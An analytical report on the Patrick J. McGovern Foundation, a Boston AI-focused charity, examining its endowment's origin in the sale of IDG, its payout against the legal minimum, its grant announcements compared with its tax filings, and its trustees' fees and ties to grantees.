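# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation: Endowment, Grantmaking and Governance

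## The foundation's legal form and the source of its money

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a Boston charity that funds the use of artificial intelligence and data by nonprofits, universities and public bodies. It also funds some work on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions through which societies control the technology. The foundation had assets of about $1.5 billion at the end of 2024. Its endowment, the invested assets from which it pays for grants and running costs, comes from the fortune of Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014), who founded the technology publisher International Data Group (IDG) in 1964.

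McGovern took a degree in life sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959 and made his money from computer magazines. His company, IDG, published *Computerworld*, *PCWorld* and *Macworld*, and owned the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and a venture capital business. In 2015 IDG had revenue of $3.8 billion and 13,200 employees, according to Forbes figures in Caixin Global's *China’s Oceanwide, IDG Capital to Buy U.S. Tech Publisher* (2017). McGovern had been interested in the brain since he was a student, and in 2000 he and his wife, Lore Harp McGovern, promised MIT a gift for a brain research institute that they expected to reach $350 million, according to MIT News' *McGoverns commit $350 million to MIT for brain research institute*. The foundation also leaned towards neuroscience at first, and Devex's directory entry, *Patrick J. McGovern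 Foundation*, still describes it as a supporter of the field. It turned to AI in 2020, when Vilas Dhar became president.

### The rules for a private foundation

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a private foundation under US law, which means a charity funded mainly by one donor, family or company. Like other charities, it is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct their gifts. Private foundations face less outside pressure than public charities, which have to keep raising money from many people, so Congress has imposed extra rules on them since 1969. One rule requires the foundation to file a public tax return each year, Form 990-PF, listing its assets, spending, grants, trustees and pay.

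Another is a minimum level of charitable spending, about 5% of investment assets a year. A foundation whose investments average $100 million, for example, first sets aside 1.5%, or $1.5 million, as the cash that the law presumes it needs for its charitable work. Five per cent of the remaining $98.5 million is $4.925 million. From this it subtracts its tax on investment income, which is 1.39% of interest, dividends and realised gains after costs. If that income came to $4 million, the tax would be $55,600 and the foundation would have to spend at least $4,869,400, known as its distributable amount. Grants and the reasonable costs of charitable work both count towards the minimum and are together called qualifying distributions. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend the money and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. It can carry any excess forward for five years and set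 it against later minimums.

The McGovern foundation's return for the year to June 2016, whose raw data Siviq republishes, shows that its cash averaged $1,381,516, which set its minimum payout at $68,040. The foundation spent $1,197,160. Together with a larger excess from the year before, this left it with $10.8 million in excess spending to carry forward.

The ban on self-dealing bars a foundation from buying from, selling to or lending to its insiders in almost all cases, even on terms that favour the foundation. Insiders include large donors, trustees, senior managers, their close relatives and companies they control. An insider who breaks the rule owes a tax of 10% of the sum involved for each year, and 200% for failing to undo the deal. The law allows reasonable pay for necessary services, so members of the McGovern family can draw fees for their work on the board. A separate rule usually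 limits the combined holdings of a foundation and its insiders to 20% of the voting stock of any business. A foundation that inherits more than that normally has five years to sell, so the McGovern Foundation could hardly have kept IDG permanently.

### A corporation whose directors became trustees

A private foundation can be a trust, whose trustees hold legal title to the assets, or a corporation, which owns the assets in its own name while a board directs them. The McGovern foundation is a corporation, although its board members now call themselves trustees. Its name in the records of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, still ends in "Inc". ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a database page that reproduces IRS data from the foundation's returns, lists board members as directors up to the year to June 2016 and as trustees from the year after.

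The state and year of incorporation are unclear. Granted AI, a commercial grant directory, dates the foundation's IRS ruling, which recognises its tax exemption, to 1990. 501c3lookup's *THE PATRICK J MCGOVERN FOUNDATION INC* lists the foundation as "established" in March 1990, but this appears to be the date of the same ruling, which a corporation can receive some time after it is formed.

The evidence suggests but does not prove that the foundation was chartered in Massachusetts. On its June 2016 return, the foundation listed Massachusetts as the state where it reported or had registered, but this is weak evidence because charities have to register where they operate, whichever state chartered them. One officer's title, clerk, is slightly stronger evidence because it is the traditional Massachusetts name for what most states call a corporate secretary. Only the founding articles, or a certificate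 from the state that holds them, would settle the question.

### From $216 to $1.2 billion

For years the corporation had little money or activity. In the year ending June 2012, it received $1,000 and spent $161. By June 2014, three months after McGovern's death, it had $216 left. ProPublica's figures for that year and the next four show how its finances changed.

| Year to June | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
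|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $409 | $216 |
| 2015 | $12,000,000 | $9,729,503 | $2,271,007 |
| 2016 | $0 | $1,197,160 | $1,039,610 |
| 2017 | $1,151,000,000 | $217,306,826 | $944,612,148 |
| 2018 | $217,846,127 | $10,951,347 | $1,213,426,888 |

Charitable disbursements are the cash a foundation spends on charitable purposes in a year, including operating costs. The foundation made a modest start with $12 million in 2015 and spent most of it at once. A year later it was still very small. It reported no employee earning more than $50,000, paid The Philanthropic Initiative, a consultancy, $288,200, and made five grants totaling $607,500. The grants included $500,000 for brain research, which went to a US charity that raises money for Tsinghua University in Beijing.

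The foundation then received $1.151 billion in one year and $217.8 million in the next, a total of $1.369 billion. After disbursing $228.3 million over those two years and earning some investment income, it had $1.21 billion in June 2018. The money probably came from McGovern's estate, since Devex reports that he left almost all of it to the foundation.

### Who owned IDG, and who bought it

A different account of the money appears on InfluenceWatch, a reference site on donors and advocacy groups that the conservative Capital Research Center runs. There, ownership of IDG passes to the foundation after McGovern's death in 2014, and the foundation sells the company in 2016. (Further down, the same page dates the sale to 2017.)

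The June 2016 return contradicts this. At the end of that month the foundation's assets were $20,000 in cash, $1,012,731 in savings and short-term investments, and $6,879 owed to it. The foundation reported the same total at market value, so the accounts cannot have included a large shareholding recorded at a nominal cost. It also reported that its securities had an average value of zero over the year, and that it had not held more than 2% of any business at any time in the year.

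*IDG Sold to Chinese Investors for Under $1 Billion*, from the trade publication Media Mergers, says the shares belonged to McGovern's estate, which held IDG for the foundation's benefit. Michael Friedenberg, then chief executive of IDG's publishing arm, gave a compatible explanation in MediaPost's *China Oceanwide Diversifies Global Portfolio, Acquires IDG*, saying that McGovern had wanted to put the company's ownership in the foundation, so the proceeds would go there. The buyers' January 2017 statement, in AIwire's *China Oceanwide and IDG Capital Announce Agreement to Acquire IDG*, refers to a foundation that "will be funded by the proceeds from this transaction". InfluenceWatch's version may be based on McGovern's wish.

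A probate record or the sale contract would be better evidence of ownership than a trade publication. It would also show whether the estate moved the shares to the foundation for a few months after June 2016, which is possible in theory but unlikely given the wording of the January statement.

The date of the sale is more certain. IDG brought in the bank Goldman Sachs to look for buyers in January 2016, which may be why InfluenceWatch gives the year as 2016. The buyers announced the agreement on 19 January 2017, after the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of US companies for security risks had cleared it. Akin Gump, a law firm that advised IDG, says the closing was announced on 29 March 2017. China Oceanwide, a Beijing conglomerate with interests in finance and property, bought 90% of the operating businesses, IDC and IDG Communications. The other 10% went to IDG Capital, a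 Chinese venture capital firm in which IDG was one of many investors. IDG Capital also took control of the venture business, IDG Ventures, with China Oceanwide as a minority shareholder.

The parties did not disclose the price. Media Mergers, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that China Oceanwide was to pay less than $1 billion, well below the $1.369 billion that the foundation received over two years. IDG Capital's payment for the venture business would have added to the proceeds, and the estate presumably held other property, but how much each contributed to the endowment is unknown. China Oceanwide later sold IDG to funds of the private equity firm Blackstone at an enterprise value (which includes a company's debt as well as its shares) of $1.3 billion, according to Mintz, a law firm that worked on the deal. The foundation did not benefit from the higher price because a China Oceanwide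 subsidiary owned IDG by then.

### The $217.3 million

In the year the fortune arrived, the foundation also reported charitable disbursements of $217.3 million, almost three times its total for any later year up to 2024. The 5% rule does not explain this amount, since the required minimum would have been under $58 million even if the foundation had held the whole $1.151 billion for all twelve months. The foundation had barely any staff, so running costs cannot explain it either, and nearly all of it must have been grants.

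It is still unclear who received the $217.3 million, though the grant list in the foundation's return for the year to June 2017 would show this. The foundation's announcement of Dhar's appointment in 2020 narrows the possibilities. It put grants since 2015 at more than $280 million, all "in neuroscience and information technology". The foundation's charitable disbursements from July 2014 to June 2020 total $281.8 million, but only $64.5 million without the $217.3 million. The foundation must therefore have counted the $217.3 million as grants in those two fields.

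MIT is the obvious candidate to have received the money that left the foundation. In 2000 the McGoverns promised the university $5 million a year for 20 years, rising with an index of university costs, plus an endowment in the twentieth year of 20 times the last annual gift. McGovern explained that the $350 million total assumed the annual gifts would grow by 4% a year. At that rate the twentieth gift would be about $10.5 million and the endowment about $211 million, which is very close to the amount that left the foundation. The endowment wasn't due until around 2020, but donors can pay early.

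MIT's own totals are partly consistent with this. *Vice President for Resource Development*, a report to MIT's president, lists cash gifts of $428 million in fiscal 2016, $683 million in 2017 and $498 million in 2018. MIT's fiscal year ends in June, as the foundation's did then. MIT News reports only $589 million in new gifts and pledges for fiscal 2017, so part of the cash was probably payment on earlier pledges. But the student newspaper The Tech (2017) reports a single anonymous gift of $140 million that year, which could account for more than half of the increase from 2016.

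The brain institute's annual report for the same year, MIT's *McGovern Institute for Brain Research*, fits the idea less well. It records just over $21 million in cash gifts and $23 million in new pledges. Those figures may exclude payments on old pledges, but the report describes one new $20 million commitment at length and mentions no $200 million endowment in its account of the year's fundraising.

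The self-dealing rules are a further difficulty, since a foundation may not pay off an insider's legally binding pledge. The McGoverns signed a memorandum of understanding with MIT, which may or may not have bound them. The couple's other large promise to brain research, $10 million to each of three Beijing universities in 2011, could account for only a fraction of the money. The foundation also paid out $217.3 million in one year and received $217.8 million in the next, a near-match that is unexplained and may be chance.

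The payment probably reduced the amount the foundation had to distribute for years, whoever received the money. In the year to June 2018, the foundation disbursed $10.95 million, about 1% of its assets, when the 5% rule implied a minimum of roughly $50 million. If the $217.3 million counted in full as qualifying distributions, the excess would have covered that year's minimum and those of at least the next two years.

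## Assets and giving: the tax filings against the announcements

The foundation has received little in contributions since June 2018. It reported $4.6 million in the year to June 2019, $20.9 million in 2021 and $15.9 million in 2022, and none in 2023 or 2024. According to ProPublica's figures, its assets have grown since June 2018 and its charitable disbursements have risen fivefold. Investment returns therefore explain most of the asset growth, and they have also paid for the rise in disbursements. In 2020 the foundation moved the end of its financial year from June to December, so it filed a separate return for the six months in between.

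| Period | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2019 | $14.1 million | $1.270 billion |
| Year to June 2020 | $28.5 million | $1.275 billion |
| July to December 2020 | $20.2 million | $1.474 billion |
| 2021 | $43.1 million | $1.661 billion |
| 2022 | $73.7 million | $1.395 billion |
| 2023 | $73.7 million | $1.477 billion |
| 2024 | $73.4 million | $1.528 billion |

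Disbursements rose steeply until 2022 and have been flat since. Assets fell by $266 million, or 16%, in 2022, a bad year for shares and bonds, and had recovered about half the loss by the end of 2024. Almost all the money is in investments. Impala, a database for fundraisers, lists these at $1.472 billion at the end of 2024, alongside $6.2 million in cash and $50.1 million in other assets.

The 2024 return is the latest in the public databases. A foundation whose year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November, and the McGovern foundation submitted its 2021 return on 11 November 2022 (ProPublica, 2022). Its 2025 return may therefore have reached the IRS only a few weeks ago. Its next annual announcement is probably also still to come, since it published the one for 2023 on 20 December and the one for 2024 on 17 December. The foundation has continued to make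 grants, including $250,000 to a New York University centre for work on AI and justice, which the centre reported in September 2026 in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center*.

### Why "revenue" misleads

In 2024 the foundation reported revenue of $8.3 million and expenses of $78.0 million, a deficit of $69.7 million. Yet its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) rose by $49.9 million, from $1,470.1 million to $1,520.0 million.

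Both figures can be right because the revenue line excludes most of what the investments earned. Part III of the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2023) reconciles the two. The foundation starts with its net assets at the beginning of the year, adds revenue minus expenses, and then includes any other increases and decreases. For 2024, those other changes must total $119.6 million to offset the $69.7 million deficit and produce the $49.9 million rise.

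At least $57 million of the $119.6 million was probably income that the foundation had already realised, and most of the rest was presumably gains on paper. Grantable, a commercial grant directory that republishes data from the returns, gives the foundation's net investment income for 2024 as $65.7 million, eight times its revenue. The foundation pays the 1.39% tax on this income, which includes realised gains but not increases in the value of assets it still owns.

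The most likely reason for such a wide gap is that the foundation invests through partnerships, such as private equity and hedge funds. For tax purposes, a partnership's income and gains belong to its partners as they arise, but a partner's own books may show only a change in the value of its stake. The foundation reported no revenue from selling assets in 2022, 2023 or 2024, which fits this explanation.

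Revenue can even be higher in a year with large losses. It was $18.4 million in 2022, more than in 2024, but the other changes in 2022 were a loss of $201.8 million. The $8.3 million that Granted AI lists as the foundation's "annual income" is the 2024 revenue figure, which is a poor measure of what a $1.5 billion endowment earns.

### The payout against the legal minimum

The foundation spends almost exactly what the 5% rule requires. Grantable's figures for the latest three years are as follows.

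| Year | Distributable amount | Qualifying distributions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $74,937,468 | $73,663,179 | −$1,274,289 |
| 2023 | $70,401,086 | $73,704,902 | +$3,303,816 |
| 2024 | $73,773,908 | $73,401,085 | −$372,823 |

Other figures support the 2024 numbers for both qualifying distributions and the distributable amount. The qualifying distributions are only $3,131 more than the charitable disbursements in ProPublica's data, and the difference may be equipment for charitable work, which counts towards the minimum payout although it is not an expense. The distributable amount fits the legal formula. Adding back the tax of about $914,000, dividing by 5% and then allowing for the 1.5% cash deduction gives average investments of $1.517 billion, which is between the foundation's total assets at the start of the year ($1.477 billion) and at the end ($1.528 billion).

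The foundation owed no tax on its two small shortfalls. A foundation's spending each year goes first towards any shortfall from the year before, so $1,274,289 of its 2023 spending covered the 2022 shortfall. The remaining $72.4 million exceeded the 2023 minimum by $2,029,527, which the foundation could carry forward. This covered the 2024 shortfall of $372,823 and left $1,656,704 for 2025. Without the carryover, the foundation would have had to make up the 2024 shortfall by the end of 2025 or pay a tax of about $112,000.

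Over the three years, the law required the foundation to spend $219.1 million, and it spent $220.8 million, less than 1% more. In practice, the foundation seems to base its budget on the legal minimum.

Before 2022 the foundation spent far less than 5% of its assets a year. From July 2017 to December 2021 it disbursed $116.8 million. The formula, applied to its average assets and ignoring the small deduction for tax, gives a combined minimum of about $288 million for that period, leaving a gap of about $171 million. The excess from the $217.3 million payment probably covered this gap. That excess would have been at least $159 million, and probably closer to $200 million if the money from the sale of IDG arrived only in the last months of the year to June 2017.

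The foundation could carry the excess forward for only five tax years. A short tax year normally counts as a full one, so the fifth was 2021. In 2022 disbursements rose by 71%, to just under the legal minimum, although assets were falling. The foundation was then expanding its AI work under Vilas Dhar and may have planned to spend more anyway, but the timing suggests that the payout rule contributed substantially to the increase.

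### Spending more or keeping the endowment

The foundation could legally spend faster. The usual argument for doing so is that the donor gets the tax relief at once, while the public waits decades for most of the benefit. The foundation's own view of AI is another reason. In the 2024 announcement, Dhar said that how people develop and govern AI today would fundamentally shape the future of society. If that is right, a grant made now should do more good than the same grant in 20 years, after companies and governments have settled how they use the technology. Paying out 10% a year would provide roughly another $75 million a year at first. If the investments earned 5% a year after inflation and costs, the endowment would then lose half its real value in about 13 or 14 years.

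The argument for keeping the endowment is that a payout of 5% is already hard to sustain. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, the foundation's net assets rose by 3.7%, even with $36.7 million in new contributions, while US consumer prices rose by about 21%. Over the longer period from June 2018 to the end of 2024, net assets rose by 26%, about as much as prices, but the foundation paid out well under 5% for more than half of that time. It also has no regular donors to replace what it spends. Many of its grantees are small nonprofits that it funds year after year, and spending the endowment quickly would end that support sooner. The endowment also allowed the foundation to keep grants steady in 2023, just after it had lost a sixth of its assets.

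The disagreement is mainly about whether the next few years matter much more for AI than the years after. A foundation that strongly believed they do would have reason to pay out far more than the minimum, and the McGovern foundation has not done so in any of the three latest years on record.

### What the annual announcements measure

Each December the foundation announces a total for the year and publishes a list of grants. The totals have risen every year since 2023, but the foundation has described them in different words each time. The table compares them with the sums of the published lists, the grants paid according to Impala, and the charitable disbursements.

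| Year | Announced total | Foundation's term | Sum of published list | Grants paid | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $66.4 million | "support" | $62.9 million | $65.8 million | $73.7 million |
| 2024 | $73.5 million | "charitable contributions" | $62.2 million | $66.2 million | $73.4 million |
| 2025 | $75.8 million | "charitable spend" | $63.4 million | Not yet public | Not yet public |

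The announced 2023 total, from *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), is close to grants paid. The announced 2024 total, from *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), is $7.3 million above grants paid and almost identical to charitable disbursements, which include the foundation's operating costs. The foundation appears to have changed what it was counting. If it had used the 2024 measure a year earlier, it would have announced about $73.7 million for 2023, and the total would have fallen slightly in 2024 instead of rising 11%.

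Another possibility is that the 2024 total included grants the foundation had promised but not yet paid. Its accounts give little support to this, since the balance sheet reported by Impala shows only $66,667 in grants payable at the end of 2024. However, a foundation does not have to record promises that depend on conditions.

The 2025 total probably uses the wider measure too. In *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, the foundation announced $75.8 million "in charitable spend across 149 grants", but the grants add up to $63,418,833. The average grant is about $426,000, rather than the $509,000 that the announcement implies. The $12.4 million difference is similar to the one in 2024, which is nearly all explained by $7.2 million in operating costs and $4.0 million in grants missing from the list. Some of the operating costs pay for the foundation's own technical staff, who advise nonprofits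 on data and AI, so it is reasonable to call this charitable spending, though it is not grantmaking.

The announced totals rose by 14% from 2023 to 2025. If the 2025 figure measures disbursements, the rise on a consistent basis was about 3%, and the published lists grew by less than 1%. The 2025 return will test this reading and show whether the foundation is still keeping close to the required minimum. Disbursing $75.8 million would meet that minimum if its investments averaged no more than about $1.56 billion during the year.

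The 2023 figures are slightly uncertain. Granted AI puts that year's giving at $66.5 million, slightly above the announced total. The foundation seems to have filed two returns for the year, since Civic Intelligence's *Vilas Dhar*, a page listing the returns that name Dhar, includes two for 2023. Grantable reports 2023 expenses $147,076 lower than ProPublica does, and assets higher by the same amount, as would happen if the second return corrected a single expense. Both report the same charitable disbursements.

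### The size and number of grants

The foundation makes many medium-sized grants. The median on its 2024 and 2025 lists is $400,000. In 2023 it was $345,000, but that list includes 12 instalments of $40,000 or $80,000 for an accelerator programme, and without them the median was also $400,000. The largest grants in 2024 were three of $1.5 million, and the largest in 2025 was $1.25 million. (One of the 2025 grants, for $150,000, went to ProPublica, which hosts the database of returns. The figures in the database come from the IRS.)

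The tax returns contain more grants than the lists do. Grantable counts 113 grants in 2021, 168 in 2022, 181 in 2023 and 165 in 2024, while the 2023 list has 155 entries and the 2024 list has 149. Some of the extra grants are tiny. Another directory, Grantexec, reports grants from $100 to $2.3 million, with a median of $250,000. It labels these figures 2023, but its asset total and number of grants match the 2022 return.

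### Grants to sponsors of donor-advised funds

Three of the ten largest grants in the 2024 return are missing from the foundation's public list. Grantable shows two grants to Fidelity Charitable and one to the Boston Foundation, each of about $1.1 million. Both organisations sponsor donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends later grants. These accounts are Fidelity Charitable's main business. Many of the Boston Foundation's donors also use them, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, but the Boston Foundation makes grants of its own too, so the payment to it may not have gone into such an account.

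The three grants total about $3.3 million, or 5% of the grants paid that year, and could explain most of the $4.0 million difference between grants paid and the public list. The match is not exact, partly because the foundation sometimes pays a grantee through another organisation with a different name. For example, Grantable's data includes a $1.0 million recipient whose name begins "Public Interest Technolo…", but the public list has no grantee under that name.

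The foundation had also made a grant to Fidelity Charitable before 2024. That grant, for $2.3 million, was the largest for its year in Grantexec's data. The foundation gave its purpose as "to support the charitable missions and activities of public charities", which could describe almost any grant.

A private foundation can normally count a payment to one of these sponsors towards its legal minimum straight away, even if the money stays in an account for years. Without the three payments, the foundation would have been about $3.7 million short of its 2024 minimum instead of $0.4 million. Sponsors do not have to disclose which account a later grant came from, so the public record does not show who advises on the McGovern foundation's money or which charities eventually receive it.

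### The claim of $500 million in a decade

In its 2025 announcement, the foundation said it had made $500 million in grants over the past decade, and that this made it one of the world's largest supporters of public-purpose AI, its term for AI that serves communities, nonprofits and public bodies. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* repeated the figure as the foundation's total grantmaking.

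The foundation disbursed $337.6 million from July 2017 to December 2024. Adding all of the $75.8 million for 2025 brings the total to $413.4 million, which is $87 million short of the claimed $500 million even with operating costs included. The total reaches $500 million only if it also includes the $217.3 million from the year to June 2017.

With the 2017 payment included, grants come to well over $500 million, so the foundation's $500 million figure is probably too low as a total for all grants. Grants paid from 2021 to 2024 and the published list for 2025 add up to about $299 million. Disbursements from July 2017 to the end of 2020 add at most $74 million in grants, and the 2017 payment brings the maximum total to about $590 million. Operating costs before 2021 would reduce this only a little. The foundation may have rounded its figure down or left out part of the 2017 payment.

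$500 million is much too high as a measure of the foundation's support for AI. The foundation described its grants up to 2020 as going to neuroscience and information technology, and it made the $217.3 million payment three years before it turned to AI. Its grants from July 2020 to the end of 2025 total at most about $320 million, and some of that went to other causes, such as emergency relief after the 2023 fires on Maui.

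## The trustees, the executives and the McGovern family

Five trustees control the foundation. Its 2024 return lists Patrick J. McGovern III as chair, Steven Verbinski as vice chair, Elizabeth S. McGovern as treasurer and clerk, Suzanne DiBianca as chair of the audit committee, and Vilas Dhar as president. Two, and probably three, are relatives of the donor. Dhar is a salaried executive, so DiBianca is apparently the only trustee who is neither family nor staff.

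Patrick McGovern III ran SourceForge, a website for open-source software projects, from 1999 to 2005 and then held marketing jobs at technology companies (Computer History Museum's *Patrick McGovern*). Elizabeth McGovern is a physician who founded and directs WEEMA International, a charity in southwestern Ethiopia (MIT Solve's *Elizabeth McGovern*). DiBianca is chief impact officer at the software company Salesforce and co-founded its charitable foundation (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Suzanne DiBianca*).

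It is unclear whether the board has changed since 2024. The foundation's *Our Team* page lists only Dhar and Patrick McGovern as trustees, and it is recent enough to include an executive who joined after the December 2025 announcement. But the page is mainly a staff directory, so it may omit the other three. It also describes McGovern as a member of the investment committee but not as chair of the board, so someone else may now be chair. The 2025 return will show who served that year.

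### From three directors to five trustees

The board had three members in 2015, all from the donor's family. The table lists their titles and those of later trustees, taken from ProPublica's copy of the returns. It omits the second half of 2020 because ProPublica gives no names for that period.

| Period | Elizabeth McGovern | Patrick McGovern III | Laurette or Steven Verbinski | Suzanne DiBianca | Vilas Dhar |
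|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to June 2015 and 2016 | President, clerk | Treasurer | Laurette: vice president | – | – |
| Year to June 2017 | President, clerk | Treasurer | Laurette: vice president | Trustee | Trustee |
| Year to June 2018 | President, clerk until August 2017 | Treasurer | Laurette: vice president | Trustee | Clerk from August 2017 |
| Year to June 2019 | Chair | Treasurer | Laurette: vice chair | Trustee | Clerk |
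| Year to June 2020 | Treasurer, clerk | Chair | Steven: audit committee chair | Vice chair | Investment committee chair |
| 2021 and 2022 | Treasurer, clerk | Chair | Steven: audit committee | Vice chair | President |
| 2023 | Clerk | Treasurer | Steven: chair | Audit committee chair | President |
| 2024 | Treasurer, clerk | Chair | Steven: vice chair | Audit committee chair | President |

DiBianca and Dhar probably joined in spring 2017, around the time the sale of IDG closed. Each received $12,500 for the year to June 2017 and $50,000 for the following year, so the first payment would cover three months at the same rate.

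Elizabeth McGovern, Patrick McGovern III and Steven Verbinski have each served as chair at different times. Neither DiBianca nor Dhar has been chair in any year for which ProPublica gives names.

### How many seats the family holds

The foundation's biography of the donor, *The Legacy of Patrick J. McGovern*, identifies Patrick McGovern III as his son, Elizabeth McGovern as his daughter and Laurette Verbinski as his older sister. The family therefore held all three board seats in 2015 and three of the five from 2017 until Laurette Verbinski left. The donor's widow, Lore Harp McGovern, does not appear as a board member in any of these years.

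Steven Verbinski is probably the donor's nephew. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *Victor Verbinski Obituary* (2005) names Victor's wife as Laurette Ann McGovern and one of their five children as "Doctor Steven Verbinski". The surname is rare, and Steven Verbinski first appears as a trustee on the tax return immediately after the last one that lists Laurette Verbinski, but no source states outright that the son and the trustee are the same man.

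The family therefore certainly holds two seats and very probably holds three. With three, it could decide an ordinary vote even if both other trustees disagreed. The foundation may also have a rule or custom of reserving one seat for the Verbinski side of the family, but a single succession is weak evidence for that.

### What the board controls

The board of a charitable corporation has final authority over its money and management. The McGovern trustees can hire investment managers and leave daily decisions to staff, but they remain legally responsible for the endowment, the budget and the choice of president. They could also decide to spend more than the legal minimum. The IRS and the state attorney general can act if the trustees break the law, but neither can overrule a lawful decision just because it is unwise.

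The foundation does not appear to publish its bylaws, which would show who elects the trustees, how long they serve and whether any seats are reserved for relatives. Its website menu has no heading for governance or policies. Elizabeth McGovern and Patrick McGovern III have served since at least the year ending June 2015, so any term limit must be long or allow reappointment. The returns mention an audit committee and an investment committee, but there may be others.

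A reader could probably obtain the bylaws by requesting the foundation's application for tax exemption. A US charity must show this application to anyone who asks, and it normally includes the founding articles and original bylaws. Form 990-PF also requires a foundation to attach any later changes to these documents.

### Trustee fees

Each of the four trustees other than Dhar received $100,000 in 2024. Their combined $400,000 was about 0.5% of the year's charitable disbursements and equal to the median grant.

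The fees were much larger relative to grants when the foundation was small. In the year to June 2016 it paid its three directors $50,000 each, which together came to about a quarter of the $607,500 it gave in grants. After the IDG money arrived, it raised the fee to $100,000 for the donor's two children and $75,000 for Laurette Verbinski, while DiBianca and Dhar received $50,000 for a full year. In the year to June 2020 it paid DiBianca and the family members the same amount for the first time, $84,305 each, and since 2021 all four have received $100,000. The two McGoverns and two Verbinskis have received about $2.6 million since July 2014, not counting the second half of 2020.

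The self-dealing rules allow trustees only reasonable pay, meaning what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. If a foundation paid a trustee $100,000 for work with a market rate of $60,000, the trustee would have to repay the extra $40,000 and would owe $4,000 in tax for each year until they did. Whether the McGovern fees are reasonable depends largely on the hours worked. A foundation must report each trustee's average weekly hours on its tax return, but ProPublica's summary omits them.

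The arguments for an unpaid board are that fees reduce the money available for grants, that trustees who set their own fees have a personal interest in the amount, and that good candidates may serve without pay. The Cummings Foundation, another Massachusetts funder, reportedly pays its trustees nothing, and its board includes the chief investment officer of Boston Children's Hospital. A former president of Harvard is among its emeritus trustees.

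Supporters of fees reply that overseeing $1.5 billion is demanding work with legal risks, and that a foundation can expect more preparation from people it pays. Fees also let people serve who cannot afford to work unpaid. This last argument is weaker for the McGovern foundation, where the donor's relatives probably hold three of the four paid seats.

The trustees' fees are too small to affect the foundation's giving much, so how it sets them matters more than the amount. Every trustee except Dhar has a direct interest in the $100,000 fee, and those four oversee Dhar's salary. One remedy is to use outside evidence on pay. Under the Ford Foundation's *Committee Charter for the Audit Committee* (2022), a committee of only independent trustees sets the officers' pay and recommends the trustees' pay to the board, using data from comparable organisations. The McGovern foundation may do something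 similar, but it has not published its procedure. It would have difficulty forming such a committee if "independent" excluded both relatives and staff, because only DiBianca would qualify.

### Melinda Cantor and Vilas Dhar

The first salaried executive in ProPublica's data is Melinda Cantor, who was executive director. She received $173,077 in the year to June 2019, which is exactly 20 weeks' pay at $450,000 a year, so she probably started around February 2019. She received $454,327 the next year.

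Dhar was already a trustee when he became president in 2020. He had become clerk in August 2017 and later chaired the investment committee. The foundation's return for the year to June 2020 still listed him as a trustee with a $50,000 fee, which suggests that his salary began in the second half of 2020. The foundation announced him as its "inaugural president", but Elizabeth McGovern had held that title on the returns from 2015 to 2018. Dhar was the first president to run the foundation as a salaried job. He kept his seat and vote on the board that oversees him. He has also served on the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

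In 2024 Dhar received $821,376, plus $58,699 in benefits and other compensation. His pay was about 80% higher than Cantor's in her last full year, but the job had also grown, since charitable disbursements had more than doubled. His pay has barely changed since 2021, when it was $822,516, so it has fallen by about 14% after inflation. The next-highest earner in 2024, the finance chief Karen Kelley Gill, received $403,501.

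### Vivian Schiller's appointment

The foundation now has a chief executive as well as a president. Vivian Schiller, a former head of the US public broadcaster NPR, holds the new post, according to the foundation's team page and the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Vivian Schiller*. She joined the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, in January 2020 to lead Aspen Digital, its technology and media programme (Aspen Institute's *Vivian Schiller*).

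Neither profile gives the date of her appointment. The foundation quoted her as head of Aspen Digital in its 2025 grants announcement, *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, which Devex covered on 16 December, so she almost certainly started after that, most likely in 2026.

The foundation does not explain on its team page how Dhar and Schiller divide their duties. Dhar seems to have kept much of the external work, since the director of his office manages external affairs, policy and partner relations. That would leave Schiller to run the organisation, but their duties may overlap, because another member of Dhar's office works on organisational strategy. The page lists Dhar as a trustee and gives Schiller no board title. It is also unclear whether she reports to him or directly to the board, which would determine who is in charge of the staff. If she started in 2026, her pay will first appear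 on that year's return, which the foundation can file as late as November 2027.

### Grants to organisations with ties to the foundation

The Aspen Institute received $1.25 million in 2025, the largest grant on that year's list, for work on public understanding of AI and AI policy. The foundation did not say the money was for Aspen Digital, but the subject is close to that programme's work, and Schiller praised the foundation's funding in the announcement. The Institute appears to have received the same sum in 2024, when she also led Aspen Digital.

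There is no public evidence that the grants influenced Schiller's appointment, or that her appointment influenced the grants. Foundations often recruit from organisations they fund because they already know the people. The 2025 grant was also roughly in line with others, as four other organisations received $1 million each. A conflict of interest could arise if Schiller helped decide future grants to the Institute.

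Patrick McGovern III has a tie to another grantee, The Tech Interactive, a science museum in San Jose, California. The Computer History Museum's undated profile describes him as a board member there. The foundation gave The Tech Interactive $200,000 in 2025 for its Tech for Global Good programme, and the foundation's team page lists him on that programme's executive council. Such overlaps are common, and the self-dealing rules do not generally prohibit a grant to a public charity that shares a board member with the foundation. The usual safeguard is for the trustee to disclose the tie and take no part in the decision.

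Some large foundations publish their rules for these cases. Under the Ford Foundation's *Trustee and Officer Code of Ethics and Conflict of Interest Policy*, the audit committee reviews proposed grants to any organisation where a trustee, an officer or a member of their immediate family is a director or employee. A rule like that would cover the museum grant if McGovern was on the museum's board at the time, but not the Aspen grants, which were made before Schiller joined the foundation. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* requires trustees and staff to disclose potential conflicts and bars them from the decision unless the foundation has resolved the conflict under the policy.

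The McGovern foundation may well have a similar policy, but it does not appear to have published one. Its tax return would not show whether it has one, because Form 990-PF lacks the question about written conflict-of-interest policies that the IRS includes on the annual return for public charities.

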